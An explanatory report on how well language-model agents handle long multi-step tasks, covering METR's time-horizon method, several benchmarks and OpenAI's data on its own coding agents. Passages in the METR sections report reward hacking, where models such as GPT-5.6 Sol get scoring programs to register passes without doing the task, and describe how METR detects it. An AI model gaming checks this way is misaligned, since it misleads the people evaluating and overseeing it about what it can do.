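# Capability limits of language models on long, difficult multi-step technical tasks

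## What is a long, difficult task for a language model?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are well-known examples. People use them to answer questions, write software and solve mathematical problems, and increasingly give them whole jobs that take hours and many separate actions. A model that does very well at the shorter tasks can still fail at these longer jobs.

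The best models now solve reasoning problems that would have counted as original research a few years ago, as Chen, Wang and Qu point out in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on how models cope with long tasks. They do much worse on long projects. In November, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests in which every request builds on the code the model has written so far. It completed the whole project in 6.9% of its attempts. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tested a range of leading models on 32 everyday office and household projects spread over dozens of web applications, and none of the models finished a single project.

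Most people would call the research problems harder than the projects. Why do models that can solve the research problems fail at the projects, and will these failures go away as models improve? These questions are difficult to answer partly because "hard" can mean several different things.

### From model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is a language model in a loop where it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it stops. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that supplies the tools, manages the model's memory, and runs the loop. Chen and colleagues also include the logic for retrying after a failure.

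One of the software projects illustrates the loop. The agent had to move an old application onto newer versions of the software it runs on, without changing how the application behaves. The harness gives the model this instruction, and the model replies with a command to read some source files. The harness runs the command and adds the files' contents to the model's input. Then the model starts editing. In one attempt, it upgraded Guice, a library that connects the parts of a Java application, from version 2.0 to 5.1. It then compared the new application with the original and found that the upgrade had changed where two web requests ended up. It undid the upgrade, and the attempt passed. In an attempt of its own, GPT-6 Astra made the same upgrade, though nobody had asked for it, and Zeng and colleagues list that attempt among the failures.

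In this report, a step is one action or one unit of reasoning whose result later steps depend on. Reading, editing, comparing and undoing are all steps.

Between actions, the model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and developers can set how much to allow. *EverydayBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, passed 29.87% of everyday digital tasks at the lowest setting and 45.45% at the highest. Extra reasoning seems to help mainly on tasks that require working something out. The gain was largest for analysis (18.18% to 54.55%) and much smaller for looking things up (31.25% to 43.75%). Similarly, *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that, in 840 runs on 14 routine tasks, the low setting was good enough and produced about 43% less text.

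The instruction, files, test results and reasoning accumulate during an attempt. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an attempt outgrows the window, some of the text has to be left out, and the harness largely determines which parts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model did with two harnesses on a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. It scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Better harnesses don't always make such a large difference. In Chua's everyday projects, the best result rose only from 31.5% to 38.5% of subtasks.

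### Four kinds of difficulty

In some long tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. In one *Multi-step SWE* project, the agent has to write an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for the language Lua, then update it from version 5.1 of the language to version 5.5. Each request starts from the code the agent left behind, including its flaws. Version 5.3 adds a separate type for whole numbers, so an awkward early choice about how to store numbers would make this step harder. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, met 56.8% of the individual requests but completed whole projects in only 18.5% of attempts.

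That gap alone doesn't prove that length is the cause, since later requests might be harder. Chua offers a better comparison, in which results on the same subtasks, marked by the same criteria, were substantially worse inside a complete project than on their own.

The steps of a long, difficult task depend on one another. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A thousand copies of the model could work on them in parallel and finish in an hour. A mistake in one problem does not affect the next, so a model that solves nine in ten would still get about 900 right. The long tasks that cause trouble are those that cannot be divided among workers who do not communicate. METR's typical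 example is debugging a complex system, where each repair brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Single steps can be hard too. A research-level mathematics problem fits in a paragraph and needs no files or colleagues, but solving it requires an insight. Software tasks can also require one. Some requests in *Multi-step SWE* ask the agent to speed up the encryption routines in a widely used library, and full marks require a bigger speedup than the benchmark's reference solution achieves. An agent can understand such a request perfectly and have hours left, but still not find a way to make the code fast enough.

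A task can also be difficult because the model has to keep track of a lot of material. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test built on four multi-week office projects with nearly 2,000 source files between them, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. The company, which compares AI models, worked out how many files a model must read to get each item on its marking scheme right. As of June 2026, the stronger models passed about 55% of the items that needed only the instructions and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. A lot of material doesn't by itself make a task long. METR points out that searching ten million words for one sentence is easy to divide among many searchers. Nor does a long task always require a large context window. An agent can take thousands of steps with a small one if the harness keeps summarising, at the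 risk of losing something that turns out to matter.

The fourth kind is messiness. A messy task has unclear goals, scattered information, other people involved or no quick test of success. A verifiable task does have such a test, because a program can check its result quickly and without judgement. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* covers an experiment at Princeton University in which agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Any program can read the bank balance at the end, but that check comes too late to help the agent on day 40. The agent cannot see how satisfied its customers are and may not learn of a bad decision until they start to leave.

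People blame many failures on messiness, sometimes wrongly. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a study that put agents into a simulated software company with 101 assignments. On each one, 26 simulated colleagues held scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. GPT-6 Astra fully completed eight assignments (7.92%). The researchers also ran a version in which the agents received every requirement at the start. The share of completed assignments did not change, according to a Russian-language summary, *В бенчмарке SWE-CoWork агенты не смогли выполнить и 8% реальных задач* (Lordwind, 2026). A small effect would be easy to miss with so few assignments completed, but most of the difficulty probably lay in the work itself rather than in finding out what the colleagues wanted.

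Real projects mix all four, and so do most of the tests that imitate them. In June, the best model met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks in the AA-Briefcase projects. Although these projects look long, each task is a separate run, and the agent does not carry over what it produced the week before. The low score is therefore evidence about how models handle scattered and contradictory material, much more than about how they handle long chains of steps.

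### Steps and hours

Two common measures of a task's length are the number of steps it involves and the time it takes a skilled person. Chen and colleagues use the first, defining a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment needed to complete it. METR uses the second. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

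The number of steps in a task often doesn't match its difficulty. Copying 300 addresses from one form into another takes hundreds of steps and no thought. A fault that takes an expert a day to find may need only a one-line repair, and a model that recognises the symptom can go straight to it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they look fewer things up.

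Chen and colleagues treat the horizon as a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. But if an agent and a person need different numbers of actions, the step count depends partly on who does the task. The horizon could instead be defined as the smallest number of steps that would complete the task, but nobody knows that number for a real project. The count also depends on what is called a step. Zeng and colleagues count a whole engineering request, allotted two to four hours, as one step, so a project of eight "steps" can contain a great many actions.

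Human working time avoids these problems but has others. It depends on who does the task. METR's professionals start each task without background, as a new employee would, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time. Human working time also doesn't measure how long the agent will run. Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 24 minutes on average on a task from one of the multi-week office projects.

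### Once, or every time

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 70% of the time. In three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.7³, or about 34%. Researchers call the first probability pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats them as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound on what a model can do.

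Whether a model must succeed consistently or only occasionally depends on whether anyone can recognise a failure and how much harm a failure does. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can discard nineteen bad proofs and keep the twentieth. A firm that lets an agent pay its invoices every night can't discard failures this way, so it needs reliability, meaning that the model succeeds consistently when it repeats the same task under the same conditions.

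This arithmetic holds for repeated attempts at one task if the attempts are independent, a condition that *Bank-World* (2026) states explicitly. It does not necessarily hold for an average over many tasks. If a model always solves seven tasks out of ten and never solves the other three, its average is also 70%, but over three attempts, the share of tasks it solves at least once and the share it solves every time are both still 70%. Real models fall between these two cases. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5, a model from August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest.

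Newer models differ greatly in how reliably they repeat a success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports twenty attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding twenty times in a row, averaged over the tasks, was only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of all attempts, and its estimated chance of twenty successes in a row was 46.89%. If its chance of success had been 58.31% on every task, the chance of twenty in a row would have been about 2 in 100,000, so it must have succeeded on largely the same tasks each time.

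### Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

Developers use the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time when they train models. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, the model attempts a task many times, a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely. The method suits code that has to pass tests and mathematics with known answers, because marking is quick and requires no judgement. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a high pass@k with a low success rate on single attempts suggests that the model can already produce solutions but does not do so consistently, which is a reason to try such training but does not predict how much it will help. The method is harder to use when every attempt fails, because there is no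 success to make more likely, or when the task is messy, because attempts cannot be marked quickly. It is also harder to use on long tasks, because a single "fail" after several thousand steps does not show which of them went wrong. Chen and colleagues found this last problem throughout the work they surveyed, and found that researchers responded in similar ways, by marking intermediate steps as well as the result.

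## How long a task can models complete, and how is that measured?

The best language models can now complete some technical tasks that would take a skilled person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives this figure for GPT-6 Astra, citing the news site The Information, and adds that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures refer to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November.

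The same model, GPT-6 Astra, completed very few of the chained software projects in *Multi-step SWE*. The two results are compatible because a time horizon is a much narrower measurement than "a week's work" suggests.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It wanted one scale for models ranging from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to recent models that write whole programs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no existing test had both questions easy enough for GPT-2 and questions hard enough for recent models. So METR combined three sets of tasks and ordered all the tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them.

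The shortest tasks are 66 single-step pieces of software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench, at the other end, is a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Most of the tasks in between come from HCAST, which covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest tasks. The agent has to write a program that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies, and recognises duplicates. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

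People and models work from the same materials. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes each task as consisting of written instructions, a place to submit the solution, and a program that marks it as a success or failure.

METR first times its contractors, who have about five years of relevant experience on average and are asked to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The geometric mean suits times that differ by multiples because one very slow person affects it less. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks in the suite it used until November,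 often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

To test a model, METR first runs it on a small development set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in a larger set, with limits on time and the amount of text. The original study used around eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The evaluation takes one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and some tasks need repairs.

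An agent may get the scoring program to register a pass without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and p is the model's predicted chance of completing it. The left side is the log-odds of success, which are zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. α reflects the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two lowers the log-odds by as much as going from eight hours to sixteen. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds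 are zero, so t = 2^(α/β).

Some of the tasks are closely related, and Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks in the second suite. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that a model doesn't get a long horizon just by being good at one kind of problem.

### A worked example

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers are enough to recover the curve of success rate against task length.

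At a 50% success rate the log-odds are 0, and at 80% they are ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes is log₂(289/27), or about 3.42 doublings. The log-odds therefore fall by β = 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41, each time the task length doubles.

The curve predicts a success rate of about 43% on an eight-hour task. Eight hours is 480 minutes, which is log₂(480/289), or about 0.73, doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The log-odds of success are therefore −0.73 × 0.41, or about −0.30, which converts to a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.30), or about 0.43.

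By the same arithmetic, the model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and about 22% of 40-hour tasks, if the curve still holds at that length. Because success declines so gradually with task length, a small improvement in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon. Suppose another model has a curve with the same slope and succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of about five hours, where Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 50% of the time. Its log-odds there are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so its horizon is twice as long.

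The shallow slope also explains why nobody reports a 99% horizon, although many employers would care more about it than about the 50% horizon. On this curve, Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could easily distort the result.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems, then replaced METR's curve with a formula in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two formulas ranked the models in nearly the same way and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, so a good fit to either one is weak evidence about why models fail on long tasks.

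### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

METR has used three versions of its task suite. Time Horizon 1 (TH1), from March 2025, had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR replaced it with TH1.1, which had 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. The November 2026 update, TH2, added much longer tasks. The same model can have different horizons on different suites, so those horizons aren't directly comparable. The 50% horizons below are for models that METR measured on both TH1 and TH1.1. They are in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in parentheses.

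| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks and testing software, although the model had not changed. METR attributes most such differences to the new tasks and to chance, and a smaller part to the new software. Two of the five models it compared on both the old and new software, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, probably because its harness suited them.

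METR also used TH1.1 for later models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra's estimate of a working week comes from TH2, and Faisal gives neither an interval nor a success rate for it. If it is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, and Astra's success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's, a 40-hour week would correspond to an 80% horizon of under four hours.

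How fast the horizon is growing depends on the suite and the starting date. Since 2019, METR found a doubling time of 196 days, or a little over six months, which it rounds to seven. The two suites match on this figure partly because METR carried over the oldest models' TH1 values instead of retesting them. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on TH1 and 131 days on TH1.1. For models since 2024, it is 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1.

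Part of the apparent acceleration between the suites comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite gives older models shorter time horizons and recent models longer ones, which steepens the trend. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) in the November update lies between the two recent TH1.1 figures, so it doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up again.

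The growth looks exponential so far. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where growth would level off. That is a sensible reason to leave the curve out, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown later.

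### Why long horizons became unreliable

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models usually fail. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

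METR's suite had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member counts 19 software tasks in the suite with an estimated length of more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Because it failed so few of the longest tasks, the data put only a weak upper limit on the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, insisted on Twitter that the estimate really was that noisy.

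The shallow curve makes the problem worse. At Claude Opus 4.5's slope, an error of ten percentage points in the success rate on tasks near the horizon can double or halve the estimated horizon. Such an error is plausible when there are only a few dozen long tasks and some of them are related. The 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, which are more numerous and more often have measured times, so it will remain measurable for longer.

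Choices in the analysis also matter more for the longest time horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the newer values in the January column above are somewhat too high. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current task suite.

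Cheating affected the measurement most for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June. METR obtained horizons of 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and it didn't consider the figures robust. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as successes raises it. Neither is obviously right, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task but might have been able to do it honestly. The choice makes little difference when cheating is rare.

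METR responded by adding tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, which brings the horizon of current models back within the range of the test. But timing people on a task of several weeks is expensive, and Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also included open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did worse. The new suite should therefore be better than TH1.1 at separating the strongest models from one another. The accuracy of a week-long horizon depends on how well experts can estimate the length of work that few people have been timed on.

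### Are the tasks too clean?

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. One of his reasons is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR's own paper supports. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgements. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource sparingly or penalise it for a mistake, whereas in real work one wrong command can delete a customer's data.

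METR accepts nearly all of this. It made the tasks self-contained to make the comparison fair to both models and people. It also reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running a scoring program. Marcus, another critic, praises the care taken with the tasks and the caution of the technical report. He objects that METR's blog and tweets dropped the qualifications, and that other people then went further. He cites a claim that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take over an hour.

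On this point the critics are right about popular readings of the chart, and METR mostly agrees with them. Witkin's stronger conclusion, that it is hard to say what of substance the benchmark measures, doesn't follow. Going from a few minutes to many hours on well-specified software tasks is a large change in what models can do, even if an employer can't use it to predict how they would perform in a particular office.

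### Does the small human sample matter?

Witkin also complains that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This background suggests that they are competent, but it also makes them unusual. With about four attempts per task, some of which fail, a task's recorded length may depend on two or three people.

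METR expects its human completion times to be too long, because the contractors start without background. But dropping failed attempts biases the times downward, since someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much these errors matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

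It makes sense that the doubling time holds up better, because doubling every human time would double every horizon without changing how fast the horizons grow. Only an error that is proportionally larger or smaller for longer tasks can change the trend. ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that he couldn't test. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart suggests. Estimated times could also distort the trend. If experts overestimate long tasks more than short ones, the true growth is slower. Errors in estimated times are a bigger concern for TH2 than for the earlier suites.

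### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Marcus calls the whole approach flawed because it treats the time a person needs for a task as the task's difficulty for a model. The two don't always match, as in the previous section's example of copying addresses. One can check how often they differ on METR's own tasks.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this assumption using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, fitted to the data and shared by all models. They also estimated how difficult each task was for the models, allowing for similarities within task families and chance differences between tasks.

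Overall, human time was a good guide to difficulty, so Marcus's objection doesn't invalidate the measure on these tasks. But the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 20-minute task in the suite was hardly harder for models than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the chart shows both as a tenfold increase. The curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

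On TH1.1, the horizon doubled about six and a half times between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). About three of those doublings took place below 30 minutes and required less improvement than the later ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon grew exponentially, and the flat region doesn't cast much doubt on the newest horizons, which are far above it. But there could be another flat region, or a steep one, among tasks that take weeks, and detecting it would require many more such tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the relation between human time and difficulty alongside the horizons, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks.

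A METR researcher had already tried flexible curves and found no improvement, which Nguyen and Fithian attribute to his fitting a separate curve for each model. He also found that giving all models the same slope β improved predictions. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of their 12 measures and used the shared-slope version as their baseline.

Lewis (2026) makes a more general objection in *General capability*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has units like a thermometer's degrees, each of which means the same amount of extra heat, so the shape of a chart can't show whether AI itself is improving exponentially. This seems right, and it applies to test scores at least as much as to time horizons. A doubled horizon is a fact about a set of tasks and doesn't imply that the model became twice as capable.

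### What a horizon does not mean

A 40-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 40 hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. The model may finish them in a small fraction of that time.

A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of somebody's job. METR's tasks do not require the prior knowledge of a project that most real work draws on. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score.

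The horizon also applies only to the kind of task in the suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though the data were often less reliable. Horizons in those areas also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model with a horizon of a week in software could have a horizon of minutes in another area.

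## Do test scores carry over to real research, engineering and office projects?

Some of the largest recent gains have come on hard problems with clear answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025, and 14 months later GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. Between the two results, Epoch AI corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but these changes account for little of the rise.

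Agents have had a similar success in software. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Agents working under one engineer translated its 535,496 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days.

Both jobs came with an unusually complete specification. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, and anyone unsure how the new version of Bun should behave can run the old one and look. A clear specification helps a great deal, but it isn't always enough. Models solved only two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős within a fixed budget. Most work doesn't come with a specification this clear. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree at the end about whether the work was good.

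### OpenAI's record of its own agents

The most detailed evidence from real work comes from OpenAI, whose researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) estimates that the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

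Nobody wrote these tasks as a test, so they don't come with a scoring program. In its first report, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated this method for the comparison between March and October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the success rates in the two reports can't be combined into a single series.

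The method could make the agents look better than they are. A classifier may accept a result that looks right but is wrong, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably also makes the agents look better, because the outcomes of vague requests are the hardest to establish.

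On the other hand, counting only unaided successes leaves out a lot of useful work. In the September data, a researcher had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so including those tasks more than doubles the number of successes. Researchers also sometimes step in because they have changed their minds about what they want, not because the agent is failing.

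The trend is harder to interpret than the level, because researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may account for part of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of one kind of job and 25% of another, the highest and lowest rates OpenAI gives for particular kinds of work. If the easier kind makes up one job in five, the overall success rate is about 36%. If researchers raise that share to two in five, the overall rate rises to about 47%, even though the agents have not improved.

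There are signs of a shift like this. Between January and August, agents' output grew notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, two of the things they do best. But researchers also delegated higher-level and longer tasks over time, which pushes the success rate down. People outside the company seem to have done the same. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that the share of individual users who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

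Researchers have also changed how they supervise agents. A Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. A researcher watching four agents has less time to step in, so some tasks may have counted as unaided in October only because nobody was watching, when they would have counted as aided in March.

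Even so, these changes probably don't explain most of the rise. In the example above, doubling the share of easy work added 11 points, about half of the actual increase on two-to-four-hour tasks. That example is extreme because it includes only the easiest and hardest work. METR's tests, in which researchers can't choose what to delegate, also show large gains this year.

OpenAI's success rates vary more by type of work than between March and October. The rates below cover August to mid-October and come from OpenAI's November report, as given by OpenAI, TechRadar and the Russian-language article. Some categories are broad, and others are single activities.

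| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users, is surprisingly at the bottom. Programs can test whether such code works and how fast it runs, so it would usually be expected to suit a language model better than communication does. One possible reason it doesn't is that inference code has to be both correct and fast inside a large existing system, while a slightly clumsy summary is still usable.

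An agent that fails more than half the time can still be very useful. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The questions were hypothetical, but actual use is heavy, with the median researcher's use in October coming to $2,400 a day at list prices. A failed attempt doesn't set a researcher back much if she notices the failure quickly and can try again or finish the job herself.

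### Sixteen minutes or several hours?

METR's results suggest much higher success rates than OpenAI's agents achieved. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, it should complete about 83% of three-hour tasks and about 76% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents, which may not all have run on that model, completed 46% and 35% of tasks of roughly those lengths. Newsroom America notes that OpenAI reports worse results on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and that people disagree about what the gap means.

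Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He calculated that agents' success rate drops below 80% on tasks longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini Argon model. Estimates from benchmarks were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and six hours for Google, 41 times as long. He could make little use of data from Anthropic, which has published less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's recent study of Anthropic's pace of development.

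Naam is comparing two very different quantities, and some of the gap comes from how he obtained each of them.

The nine hours is an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the index, and the benchmark figures extend this pattern to newer models. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours. That is only 15 times as long as 16 minutes, so more than half of the 33-fold gap comes from the extrapolation.

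The size of the gap also depends on whose time is measured. METR's contractors start each task without background, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to researchers who already know the project, a job that OpenAI lists as 16 minutes might take one of METR's contractors more than two hours. A tenfold difference would shrink the 15-fold gap to 1.5. A threefold difference, which may be more typical, would leave a fivefold gap. Naam argues that his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are too large to be explained this way. He is right about those gaps, but it is much less clear that the same is true of the 15-fold one.

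Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This is fair for testing METR's chart, since METR repairs or removes tasks with confusing instructions, but it would be wrong for measuring how much an agent gets done at OpenAI, where ambiguous requests are part of the job.

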